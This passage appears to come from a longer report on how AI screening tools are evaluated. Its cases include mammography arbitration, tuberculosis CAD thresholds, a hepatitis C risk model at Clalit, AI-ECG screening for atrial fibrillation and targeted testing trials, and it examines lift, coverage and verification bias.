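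The 22 readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases, 3,449 from the human arm and 5,283 from the AI arm. They saw the current mammograms, any from the previous round, and notes of the human readers' opinions. For the AI arm, they also saw the boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas. The table gives the share of women recalled in each group. The pre-arbitration figures count a recall by either reader.

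| | Human arm, before → after arbitration | AI arm, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Women without cancer | 8.7% → 3.5% | 11.8% → 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm recalled more than twice as many of the interval and next-round cancers as the human arm. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The final detection rate was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior, so the software could replace the second reader without measurable harm.

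The panels overruled the software in 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. Inaccurate marks by the software may explain some of these decisions. Of the 84 cases in which the researchers knew the cancer's location, the software had marked the wrong place in 36, the cancer along with other areas that were not cancer in 20, and only the cancer in 24. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the software had located one but not another.

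Earlier mammograms probably contributed too. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. A reader who sees that a shadow has not changed in three years has some reason to dismiss it, and the software does not use earlier images. By the end, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options.

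The panels also correctly rejected 2,307 of the software's recalls of healthy women. Accepting every recall the software made would have caused about 25 more false alarms for each additional woman with cancer recalled, and would have raised the overall recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. Fan and colleagues used an American estimate in which catching one cancer is worth as much as sparing 162 healthy women a recall. By that estimate, the extra recalls would have been worthwhile if further tests had found the cancers, but this is doubtful where the software pointed to the wrong part of the breast.

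The labour saving held up better. The AI arm needed 46% fewer initial readings, even after allowing for the 8.7% of women whose images the software could not process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

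In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own summary of AIMS, Xi and Golden (2026) say that the system still has to be proven in prospective clinical practice and that AI-enabled screening could increase cancer detection rates. So far, the evidence for such an increase comes from the results before arbitration.

Even the reader study was partly a simulation. The panels knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and the first readers had made their decisions years earlier, believing that a colleague would also look. Retrospective simulations may underestimate the arbitration burden, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which examines whether readers behave differently when they know the other reader is a machine. Some evidence suggests that readers dismiss many AI flags in live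 use as well. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra look, and senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. Measuring the effect on detection requires trials in which the software's output can affect patients' care, such as MASAI in Sweden and EDITH in Britain.

### Testing everyone with a cough for tuberculosis

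Researchers can get a reference-standard result for tuberculosis within days or weeks, because a laboratory can look for the bacteria in sputum (coughed-up phlegm). This makes it practical to test even people the software classifies as healthy, which would be hard to justify if the test were a breast biopsy.

Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, did this with adults who came to health centres in India, the Philippines, South Africa, Uganda and Vietnam after coughing for at least two weeks. Everyone was to give sputum regardless of how their X-ray looked, and staff induced it in people who could not produce any. The laboratories ran Xpert, a rapid test for the bacteria's DNA, and cultured the samples that tested negative. Of 1,392 people with complete results, 303 had tuberculosis.

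The computer-aided detection (CAD) product CAD4TB scores X-rays from 0 to 100. At a threshold of 28.61, it had 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity, better than either of the two blood tests in the study. If 1,000 people like those in the study were screened and 100 had tuberculosis, CAD4TB would refer 357 for a sputum test and miss ten cases. Adding one of the blood tests, which measures the activity of certain genes, would reduce the sputum tests to 274 and still miss ten cases. But about three-quarters of the 1,000 people would then need both screening tests, which may cost more than it saves.

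The researchers handled verification bias well but the choice of threshold less well. They recruited patients prospectively but chose the threshold afterwards, picking the one that gave 90% sensitivity in those same patients. With one pair of thresholds for all five countries, the combination of CAD4TB and the blood test caught all 23 cases in India but only 62% of the 29 in the Philippines. It caught 94% of cases in men and 81% in women. The country figures rest on very few cases, but a programme in Manila would be unwise to copy the overall threshold without checking it first.

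Even testing everyone's sputum does not reliably show who has tuberculosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Among those with a high CAD score but a negative routine sputum test, more than 30% were later diagnosed, either through more thorough sputum tests or during a median follow-up of 4.6 years. Some of the software's apparent false positives may therefore have been early disease.

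### One threshold or several in Uganda

Most people in a community screening programme do not have a persistent cough, and testing sputum from all of them would be expensive. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over in Uganda, in tents near health centres and in busy places such as markets. Everyone in the analysis had an X-ray, whether or not they had symptoms, and the CAD product qXR scored it from 0 to 1.

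Staff used the score to decide who gave sputum, so this was not a silent deployment. They asked for a sample at scores above 0.5 in the first month, then above 0.2, and from the sixth month above 0.1. Because 0.1 is far below the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, the study has good data on people with slightly abnormal X-rays, whom most programmes never test. Of 7,219 people with valid Xpert results, 382 were positive.

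Most people screened, 43,886 of the 52,835, scored below 0.1. The study did not test their sputum, although about two in five reported a symptom such as a cough or fever. The researchers therefore had to assume what share had tuberculosis. They mainly assumed 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone, but also tried values up to 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence.

The difference of 0.2 percentage points matters because it applies to a very large group. At 0.1% there would be about 44 missed cases alongside the 382 found, and at 0.3% about 132. Between these two rates, the estimated sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% at a threshold of 0.1, and from 79% to 66% at the manufacturer's threshold. Verification bias is therefore still present, though smaller than in a study that tests only people with clearly abnormal X-rays. Whether the software reaches WHO's target of 90%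 sensitivity depends on how many cases there were among the people nobody tested.

Specificity hardly changes with the assumption. It was about 84% at a threshold of 0.1, whereas three earlier studies of the same product family had reported from under 50% to 62% at 90% sensitivity. Sung and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier studies counting only people with a sputum result. Those people had symptoms or abnormal X-rays, so the studies left out the many healthy people with clear lungs whom the software would correctly classify as negative.

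They then asked whether different groups should have different thresholds. Men were about four times as likely as women to test positive, and older people often had abnormal X-rays for reasons other than tuberculosis. The same score therefore meant a higher risk in a young man than in an older woman. The researchers looked for the score in each group at which about 2% of people would test positive:

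- men aged 15 to 39: 0.47
- men aged 40 and over: 0.53
- women aged 15 to 39: 0.52
- women aged 40 and over: 0.89

The researchers compared the four thresholds, which were based on age and sex, with a single threshold of 0.65 that gave the same specificity of 96.1%. Sensitivity was 76.9% with the four thresholds and 75.0% with one, or about two more cases found for every 100 present. The gain was similar when they aimed for 1% positive instead, but that difference could have been due to chance. Age and sex are easy to record, so even a small gain might be worthwhile. But the researchers derived and tested the thresholds on the same people, and the four thresholds find the extra cases by being much stricter with older women, which a programme would have to be willing to defend.

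### Fitting the threshold to the laboratory in Manila

WHO publishes a toolkit for setting CAD thresholds locally, but using it requires a full research study, which many programmes cannot manage. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method from Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières ran an X-ray truck there for anyone aged 15 or over.

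The team began with 641 X-rays from the months before it introduced CAD4TB. Radiologists had referred 224 of those people, or 35%, for an Xpert test. The team ran CAD4TB on the same X-rays and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would refer as many people as the radiologists had. The team chose 25 because it preferred to start with too many referrals and raise the threshold later.

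The team also calculated that the software could refer at most 35% of people, because the truck screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples from CAD referrals. In the first two weeks the software referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, so the team raised the score threshold for referral to 28. For the next eight months the referral rate stayed between 32% and 34%. The team then examined the Xpert results by score, found few cases just above the threshold, and raised it to 32 in July 2023. Referrals fell to about 25%. In roughly a year, the programme found 633 people with tuberculosis.

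Matching the radiologists' referral rate made the software easier for staff to accept, but it does not mean the software picked the same people. As in the AIMS silent phase, the team used the number of people flagged as a stand-in for accuracy because it was immediately available. In Tondo, the Xpert results soon followed, and the team could see the downsides of each threshold change.

The table compares four thresholds using the team's figures. The last column shows the number of additional tests per additional case, relative to the row above.

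| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Tests per case | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 2.5 | – |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 6.5 | 57 |

The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60. Compared with 28, that would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. Moving from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and missed seven cases, so finding those seven took an average of 57 tests each (last column). This figure is a better guide to the lower threshold's extra testing than the overall average number of tests per case, which barely differs between 28 and 32.

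The value of those tests depends on how else the laboratory could use them. At these rates, 30 tests a day would find 4.6 cases at a threshold of 28 and 5.5 at a threshold of 32, if the truck could X-ray enough people to use all 30 tests. If the truck's X-ray capacity is the limit and the laboratory has spare capacity, the lower threshold finds more cases.

The figure of 340 cases is an undercount. The table leaves out people who scored below 28, and they gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a clinician overrode the software. In the Philippines' 2016 national survey, 26% of people with tuberculosis had no symptoms, so some people with low scores and no symptoms probably had the disease too.

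Carnimeo and colleagues also interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials. Staff knew that CAD had performed as well as human readers in studies, but they lost confidence in it when it passed an X-ray on which they could see something wrong. One rated their confidence at 70 out of 100. Some were glad that a radiologist could override the software. Staff at first resisted raising the threshold, but accepted it after seeing how few cases scored between the old and new thresholds. Several worried more about delays than about occasional missed cases, because many people in Tondo move often for work and may have left by the time a slow result arrives. A silent deployment could not have collected these views, because staff would have had no results to disagree with.

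A threshold can also help decide whom to test twice. In *Computer-aided detection thresholds can guide repeat rapid molecular testing in TB screening*, Datta, Story and colleagues (2026) offered a second test to people in rural Haryana, India, whose X-rays suggested tuberculosis but whose first sputum test was negative. Of the 711 who took it, 17 were positive, and 16 of those had a qXR score of at least 0.9. Retesting only people with scores that high would have halved the number of second tests and missed one case. But just under half of those offered the second test took it, and the researchers again derived the threshold from the same data they used to judge it.

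### What researchers should report

Readers can judge studies like these only if the researchers report who received the definitive test, when they chose the threshold and which cases the software could not handle. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that a report of an AI accuracy study should contain, extending STARD, an older list for diagnostic tests in general. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should state what the tool is for and how it would fit into an existing or new workflow. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the guideline also emphasises where the data came from, how people labelled and prepared them, how developers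 built the algorithm, whether anyone tested it on outside data, and whether it performs fairly across groups.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline from 2022, covers the next stage, when a few staff begin using a tool's output to care for patients. Researchers who follow it report who the users were and how they were trained, how often they followed or rejected the tool's advice, what errors occurred, and any changes made to the tool during the study. Such changes can greatly affect the results. In the AIMS silent phase, the recall rate at Service 1 was 11.3% before the threshold change and 6.7% after it, a difference that a single rate of about 9% for the whole period would have hidden.

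## Outreach guided by a risk model, compared with the existing rule

A silent deployment ends before any patient hears from the clinic. An outreach study goes on to invite the people flagged, and the usual design has five steps:

1. Researchers train a model on the records of people whose disease status is known, then freeze it.
2. They score everyone eligible for screening who has no diagnosis and no earlier test.
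3. They choose a cut-off, usually a high one, because staff can contact only so many people.
4. Staff invite the people above the cut-off, and some of them come in.
5. Researchers compare the yield with that among people tested under the existing rule.

People were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The model selected one group for its high risk, and the other consists of people tested in ordinary care. The groups may also differ in why people came in and in whether an earlier test had already removed the most likely cases.

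Some studies stop at the fourth step. *AI tool successfully diagnoses CRC in real world study*, from Becker's ASC, describes Medial EarlySign software that scored 79,000 adults who were overdue for bowel cancer screening. It flagged 688 of them, and 254 (37%) had a colonoscopy. Doctors found 19 cancers, or one for every 13 colonoscopies, and 22 advanced adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The existing rule had failed to get these people screened, so many of the 19 cancers were probably additional to those it would have found. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would soon have been found through symptoms, or how many cancers 254 colonoscopies would have found in overdue patients chosen by age alone.

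### Hepatitis C screening at Clalit

*Prospective Evaluation of Machine Learning for Public Health Screening* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a hepatitis C model on members of Clalit Health Services. Clalit is the largest of Israel's four health organisations and cares for more than half the population. Its own research institute led the work, so Clalit was evaluating its own tool.

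Diagnosing hepatitis C takes two tests. An antibody test shows whether a person has ever been infected, and people who test positive are called seropositive. Some of them cleared the virus without treatment, so a second test looks for the virus itself. Only people with an active infection need the drugs, which cure more than 95% of those who take them.

The researchers built the model from the January 2013 to May 2021 records of 492,290 members aged 18 to 79 whose hepatitis C status was known. The inputs included age and other social characteristics, health behaviours, past diagnoses and laboratory results. The model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. 2 Minute Medicine's *Incorporation of a machine learning model in hepatitis C virus screening* reports an AUROC of 0.95 for XGBoost, 0.92 for logistic regression, a much simpler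 statistical formula, and 0.87 for a single decision tree. The 5% of people with the highest scores included 67.6% of those infected.

Between August 2021 and November 2022, the researchers applied the model to 1,570,296 members eligible for screening. It flagged 2,226 of them for outreach, in three risk bands. The comparison group was tested under a rule based on the 2020 recommendation of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, that every adult aged 18 to 79 be tested once. 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning model demonstrates superior screening efficiency for hepatitis C virus carriers* gives the results by band. The last column of the table is the number flagged multiplied by the PPV. This assumes that flagged members who did not come for testing were as likely to be infected as those who did.

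| Group | People flagged | PPV | NNS | Lift over the rule | Infections if everyone flagged had been tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | 677 | 15.5% | 6.5 | 158 | 105 |
| Second band | 768 | 6.9% | 14.5 | 71 | 53 |
| Third band | 781 | 6.3% | 15.9 | 64 | 49 |
| US-style rule | – | 0.1% | 1,029 | 1 | – |

Of the 164 people tested in the top band, 33 (20.1%) were seropositive. The researchers put the share of seropositive people with an active infection at 76.9%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the PPV of 15.5%. Under the rule, Clalit tested 53,403 people. Only 0.5% were seropositive, and 19.6% of the seropositive people had an active infection.

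The PPVs are extrapolations, probably because some seropositive people never had the second test, and they rest on small numbers. If the estimated infections are treated as simple counts, the top band's lift of 158 could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 250. Even so, the advantage over the rule is far too large to be chance.

The 158-fold lift also applies only to the top band. One of 2 Minute Medicine's two summaries reports it for the whole outreach group, but the same summary gives that group an NNS of 10, and dividing 1,029 by 10 gives a lift of about 103.

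### How many infections each approach found

The top band found about half as many infections as the rule did, with about 0.3% as many tests. Its 164 tests, with a PPV of 15.5%, correspond to about 25 infections, and the rule's 53,403 tests, with an NNS of 1,029, correspond to about 52. The lift does not show this difference in the total number of infections found.

Estimating the infections found in the other two bands requires the number of people tested in them. In ICT&Health's *Our predictive algorithms close 250,000+ care gaps monthly* (2026), Ran Balicer, founding director of the Clalit Research Institute, gives a round total of 500 tests for the model's list. That leaves about 336 tests for the second and third bands, which would have found about 22 infections. The model's total would then be about 47 infections, close to the rule's 52.

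The outreach found about as much disease as the rule with about one-hundredth of the tests. This saving would matter a great deal to a service short of tests or nurses, but it does not mean that the model found more disease than the rule.

The outreach may still have raised the total, because ordinary testing continued alongside it. If the 53,403 people came from the same 1.57 million members, about 3.4% of members had a test in ordinary care during the study. At that rate, ordinary care would have tested about 76 of the flagged people anyway and found about seven of their infections. The outreach would then have added about 40 infections to the 52 found under the rule. The estimate of 40 may be too high, since doctors probably test high-risk patients more often than average. A trial that left a random half of the flagged people to ordinary care could measure how many infections the outreach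 adds.

In his own, simpler comparison, Balicer says that Clalit used to find 38 cases a year among roughly 50,000 people screened for the first time, and then found 38 among the first 500 people on the model's list. Both counts are lower than the estimates of 47 and 52, perhaps because they include only infections that a second test had confirmed. The 500 were the people who came for a test out of 2,226 flagged, so calling them the first 500 on the list is misleading. Only 164 of the 677 people at the top of the list were tested.

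In Calcalist's *Prof. Ran Balicer*, Balicer describes the change as finding "one in ten" instead of one in a thousand. ynet Global's *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026) repeats the hundredfold figure in its account of a WHO report on AI in European health systems. According to ynet Global, the report attributed the project's success mainly to gradual integration into clinical work and to the explanations the system gave doctors.

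By 2026, Clalit was describing the hepatitis C model as one of a set of tools in daily use. Its system reviews patients' records overnight and makes recommendations, which a doctor accepts or rejects, and the patient then gets a text message. Balicer told ICT&Health that doctors had acted on more than 250,000 recommendations in a single month, a total that covers every condition from diabetes to osteoporosis. Neither interview includes the number of hepatitis C infections the model has found since the study, or the share of invited people who now come for a test.

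### Why a high lift can go with low coverage

The US-style rule selects people only by age, so the group tested under it is close to an average of the adult population. The model's group consists of the people it ranked at highest risk. Some of the lift comes from comparing such an extreme group with a nearly average one.

The arithmetic is simple when the alternative is testing people at random. Suppose a population of N people includes D infections. A model selects a fraction q of the population, and that slice includes a fraction s of the infections, so s is the model's sensitivity at that cut-off. The yield in the slice is sD ÷ qN, and the yield from random testing is D ÷ N. Therefore:

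Lift over random testing = s ÷ q

A risk band with a lift of 158 can still have very low sensitivity if it contains very few members. The top band held 677 of 1,570,296 members, or 0.043%. If the rule group was typical of all members, the top band contained about 7% of the infections (158 × 0.043%), so testing everyone in it would have missed about 93%. All three bands together contained about 14% of the infections.

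On the stored data, the top 5% of scores captured 67.6% of infections, a lift of only 13.5 (67.6 ÷ 5). But outreach to this larger group would find far more infections. If undiagnosed infections were as common among all eligible members as among those tested under the rule, there would be roughly 1,500 of them. The top 5% would be about 78,500 people. If 22% of them came for a test, as in the outreach, Clalit would do about 17,000 tests and find about 225 infections. That is nearly five times as many as the outreach found, and about four times as many as the rule found with 53,403 tests.

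This projection assumes that the sensitivity measured on stored data would be the same in people nobody has tested, which is doubtful. Still, it suggests that the best cut-off for finding disease was well below the one that produced the headline lift. Raising the cut-off nearly always raises the lift, as it did in the invented programme.

The model's lift would also be smaller against a better rule. Immigrants from the former Soviet bloc are an obvious group to invite in Israel, and *Implementation of a Hepatitis C Screening Program for At-Risk Former Soviet-Bloc Immigrants* (Rahamim-Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that does so at Maccabi, another of the four health organisations. If a simple rule of this kind found active infection in 5% of the people it tested, the model's lift over it would be about three in the top band and two across all three bands. The 5% figure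 would need checking, but a health service needs this comparison before it pays for a model, because a rule based on country of birth costs almost nothing to run. Randomised trials can compare such strategies directly, as DETECT Hep C did with targeted and untargeted testing in *Hepatitis C Screening in Emergency Departments* (2025).

### Who was missing from each group

Everyone the model flagged was also eligible under the rule, and 2 Minute Medicine notes that the outreach had probably removed many of the highest-risk people from the rule group. This would lower the rule's yield and inflate the model's lift over it.

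This depletion could account for up to half of the lift in the top band, and probably accounts for much less. In the most extreme case, all 500 or so people tested through the outreach would have been tested under the rule anyway. Adding them and their 47 infections to the rule group gives 99 infections in about 53,900 tests, an NNS of about 544, which lowers the lift from 158 to about 84. If only 76 flagged people had joined the rule group, the number expected from the average testing rate, the lift would still be about 140.

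The NNS does not account for low uptake, which was 24% in the top band and about 22% overall. Clalit contacted about 47 people for each infection found, which is a better guide to staff workload than an NNS of 10. Those who came may also have differed in risk from those who did not. People who remember sharing needles or having a transfusion abroad may be keener to be tested, in which case the infection rate among the untested is lower than the table assumes. But people with chaotic lives may be both harder to reach and more likely to be infected, in which case more infections were missed than the table implies.

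The model may also miss people with thin records. ynet Global reports that it draws on 25 years of patient data, but a member who arrived in Israel three years ago has only three years of data, and someone who avoids doctors may have almost none. The model can score these people, but their records contain little evidence that would place them in the top 0.14%, and their main risks may date from before the record began.

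The training data also had relatively few examples from groups that a screening programme might most want to reach, because it came from people who had been tested. *Using population-level incidence of hepatitis C virus and immigration status*, a study of 2,029,501 Clalit members by Leventer-Roberts, Dagan and colleagues, found lower testing rates among immigrants and people aged 45 to 54.

A sparse medical record can indicate higher risk. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Screening Algorithm*, Jang, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues (2025) built a hepatitis C model from the Florida records of adults who had been tested. The conference abstract of the same name (2025) lists fewer outpatient visits among the main predictors of infection. A model can use that pattern if its training data include enough infected people who seldom see a doctor. In the abstract, the top 30% of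 scores included over 90% of infected patients. This is a lift of about three, which is modest because coverage is high.

### Why the model flagged 0.14% of members

The researchers set the cut-off at the 99.7th percentile of scores in the earlier test group. If current members' scores had been distributed the same way, about 4,700 members (0.3%) would have been above the cut-off, but 2,226 (0.14%) were.

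The most likely reason is that the two populations differed. Doctors had tested everyone in the earlier group for hepatitis C, often because they suspected infection, so high scores would have been more common there than among members who had never been tested. Years of testing had also removed many high-risk people from the untested population by 2021. The score cutoff that selected the top 0.3% of the earlier group selected the top 0.14% of the new one.

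This is distribution shift, and it did no obvious harm here. The outreach group was smaller than the percentile implied, but it had a high rate of infection. In the AIMS silent phase the shift ran the other way, and the software flagged too many women. In either case, a programme that books appointments from the percentile will book the wrong number. The bands' labels, such as "top 0.1%", also describe the earlier test group, and the top band was actually the top 0.04% of current members.

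### Lower precision and lower expectations in the United States

Martin and colleagues' American model identified infected patients 6.5 months earlier than usual on its training data. The researchers simulated the costs and health effects of using the model at different levels of recall (sensitivity). They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. They looked for the recall level that gave the most health while costing less than $100,000 per QALY.

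That level was 30%, at a cost of $94,022 per QALY. Martin and colleagues report a precision (PPV) of only 0.27%, so a service would have to test about 370 people to find one infection, compared with about ten in the Israeli outreach.

The two figures come from different countries, records and definitions, so they do not show that the Israeli model is 37 times better. Much of the gap probably reflects the threshold each team chose. Clalit selected a very small group containing perhaps 14% of infections. Martin and colleagues deliberately lowered the threshold further than lift alone would justify, until finding extra infections was barely worth the cost. If their assumptions hold, a programme can be worth paying for even when 369 of every 370 tests are negative, because a blood test is cheap and treatment nearly always works.

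Martin and colleagues' result is close to the spending limit, however, and depends on training data. Slightly lower precision in real clinics, or a benefit smaller than 6.5 months, could raise the cost above 100,000 dollars. They call for a prospective evaluation.

One American evaluation in working clinics found no gain in yield with a risk model. Dieterich, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Hepatitis C Screening*, compared seven months without the model in 2022 with seven months using it in 2023 at a group of clinics. In 2023, the clinics received each patient's estimated chance of a positive test, and the factors behind the estimate, before the visit.

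| | 2022, without alerts | 2023, with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who visited | 20,699 | 22,852 |
| Patients tested | 4,930 (23.8%) | 5,249 (23.0%) |
| Active infections found | 36 | 40 |
| NNS | 137 | 131 |

The lift was 1.04, which is almost no improvement. Doctors tested about the same share of patients as before, with about the same result. But they followed up more thoroughly, giving the second test to 94% of seropositive patients, up from 85%. The share of those tests that found active infection rose from 42% to 56%. The alerts may have made staff more aware of hepatitis C, though in a before-and-after study, other changes between the two years could also explain these increases.

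The design of the alerts may explain the result better than the model's accuracy does. At Clalit the model produced a short list of people to contact, whereas doctors in the American clinics got a score for each of the 22,852 eligible patients and had to decide what to do about it. Dieterich and colleagues suggest that staff grew tired of the alerts or were wary of following them, and that future studies might send alerts only for high-risk patients. Several of the researchers worked for Gilead, which sells hepatitis C drugs, or for the company behind the alert system, and neither company had an obvious interest in a null result.

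The University of Florida has registered a study along the lines they suggest, according to the registry entry Syfrah reproduces. A model will run in the university's emergency departments, and a pop-up will recommend hepatitis C and HIV tests only for patients the model classifies as high risk.

### Atrial fibrillation at the Mayo Clinic

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, which can lead to clots and strokes. The irregular rhythm often comes and goes, so an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heartbeat for about ten seconds, may look normal in someone who has the condition. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic built a model that uses a normal-looking ECG to estimate whether the patient has atrial fibrillation at other times.

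In *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm*, Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 1,003 patients with a mean age of 74, who had risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation. The model divided them into high-risk and low-risk groups, and both groups wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The study therefore checked directly for disease in people the model would not have selected, which the Clalit outreach did not do.

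Monitoring found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 high-risk patients (7.6%) and six of the 370 low-risk patients (1.6%), so the yield was 4.7 times as high in the high-risk group. Monitoring only that group would have found 48 of the 54 cases (89%) with 63% of the monitors, a lift of just 1.4 (89 ÷ 63) over monitoring all 1,003 patients. A programme might well accept missing six cases to save 370 monitors. The lift is small because the model flagged most of the patients, who were already at raised risk when they enrolled.

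The researchers also matched each participant with a similar patient who was eligible but had not enrolled, and followed both for a median of 9.9 months. In the high-risk group, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of participants and 3.6% of the matched patients. In the low-risk group the figures were 2.4% and 0.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This second comparison combines two changes, using a model to select patients and monitoring them for weeks. Detection was 2.9 times as high as in usual care among high-risk patients and 2.7 times as high among low-risk patients, which suggests that monitoring accounted for most of the increase in both groups. The model identified the group in which monitoring would yield more diagnoses. Monitoring added about seven diagnoses per 100 high-risk patients and between one and two per 100 low-risk patients.

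Matching can balance only what the records contain. People who volunteer to wear a monitor for a month may have palpitations they have never mentioned to a doctor, or may look after themselves better than others. Neither comparison tested the model against a simpler way of choosing patients, such as taking the oldest first. The study also did not show that the extra diagnoses prevented strokes, and they may not have, because long monitoring also picks up brief episodes that may carry less risk.

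### Choosing travellers to test at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available, and had far fewer tests than arrivals. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the system that chose which travellers to test. Eva used reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system adjusts its choices according to the results of earlier ones.

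Travellers filled in a form before arrival with details such as their age, their sex and where they were coming from. Eva sorted the travellers into types and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each type. It then gave most tests to the types with high estimates, but kept some for types it had little information about. It updated the estimates with the new results and repeated the process.

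Those exploratory tests address a weakness of the Clalit design. If a programme tests only the people a model rates as high-risk, its staff never find out that the model has underestimated the risk in another group. Eva could detect a rise in infections among travellers from a place that had looked safe, but this meant using some tests on people who would probably test negative.

The researchers did not set aside any travellers for testing under another rule, so they had to estimate what other rules would have found. They used Eva's test results to estimate the infection rate for each type of traveller. For random testing, they reweighted the results to match the mix of arrivals, because Eva had tested some types much more often than others. They also modelled policies that allocated tests by each country's published figures, such as cases per head, deaths per head or the share of tests that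 were positive. They then calculated how many infected travellers the same number of tests would have caught.

By these estimates, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the policies based on published figures. For every 100 that Eva caught, random testing would have caught 54 and the best of those policies 80, so a government could have achieved most of the apparent gain over random testing using only national statistics.

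The remaining gain is substantial, partly because the published figures poorly predicted infection among travellers without symptoms. People who fly abroad on holiday are not a random sample of their country, and countries tested and counted in different ways.

Eva's lift of 1.25 to 1.45 is closer to what a health service wants to know than Clalit's much larger lift of 158. Each policy had the same number of tests, so a 25% higher yield meant 25% more infected people found. The comparison is weaker because it is modelled. It depends on Eva's own estimates of infection, which were least certain for the types of traveller it seldom tested, and a different policy might have tested more of those travellers.

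## Randomised trials and natural experiments on whom to test

The researchers at the Greek border had to estimate how many infected travellers another testing policy would have caught. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or clinics at random to different ways of choosing whom to test, then count and compare the cases found under each.

This works even though nobody knows how many people have undiagnosed disease. If researchers split a large population in half at random, each half contains about the same number of hidden cases, D. Suppose one method finds *a* cases in its half and the other finds *b* cases:

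Ratio of coverages = (a ÷ D) ÷ (b ÷ D) = a ÷ b

D cancels out, so the case counts alone show which method has the higher coverage. The Israeli hepatitis C outreach did not allow this comparison, because the model had picked one of the groups for its high risk.

The counts must include everyone assigned to each method, even people who never came for a test. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, and nobody can tell which people assigned to the other method would have accepted.

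### Hepatitis C tests for everyone or only for people at risk

The DETECT Hep C trial compared two ways of offering hepatitis C tests in emergency departments in Denver, Baltimore and Jackson, Mississippi. Neither used machine learning. In the untargeted arm, staff offered a test to every eligible patient. In the targeted arm, they offered one only to patients whose risk assessment raised concern. *Should Every Emergency Department Patient Be Offered Hepatitis C Screening* (Harden, 2026) lists some of the criteria: birth between 1945 and 1965, a history of drug use, a tattoo from an unregulated setting, or a blood transfusion before 1992.

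The table uses the results in *Hepatitis C Screening in Emergency Departments*. The numbers cured are calculated from percentages.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 73,847 | 73,651 |
| Patients offered a test | everyone eligible | 23,400 with a risk factor |
| Patients tested | 9,867 (13.4%) | 4,640 (6.3%) |
| New infections found | 154 | 115 |
| Yield per 100 tested | 1.6 | 2.5 |
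| NNS | 64 | 40 |
| Patients with a documented cure | about 14 | about 11 |

The untargeted arm found 34% more infections than the targeted arm, with a plausible range of 5% to 70%. About 68% of patients in the targeted arm had no recorded risk factor and were not offered a test, so any infections among them went undetected. A study that reported only yield would still have favoured targeting, which had the higher yield (a lift of 1.6 over untargeted testing).

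The untargeted arm found 39 more infections than the targeted arm, but it used 5,227 more tests, more than twice as many in total. That is one additional infection for every 134 additional tests. A department that could afford only 4,640 tests would find about 72 infections by offering them to everyone, compared with 115 by targeting. Jason Haukoos, who co-led the trial, told Harden that smaller departments with limited money may still choose to target, and that targeting has value for them.

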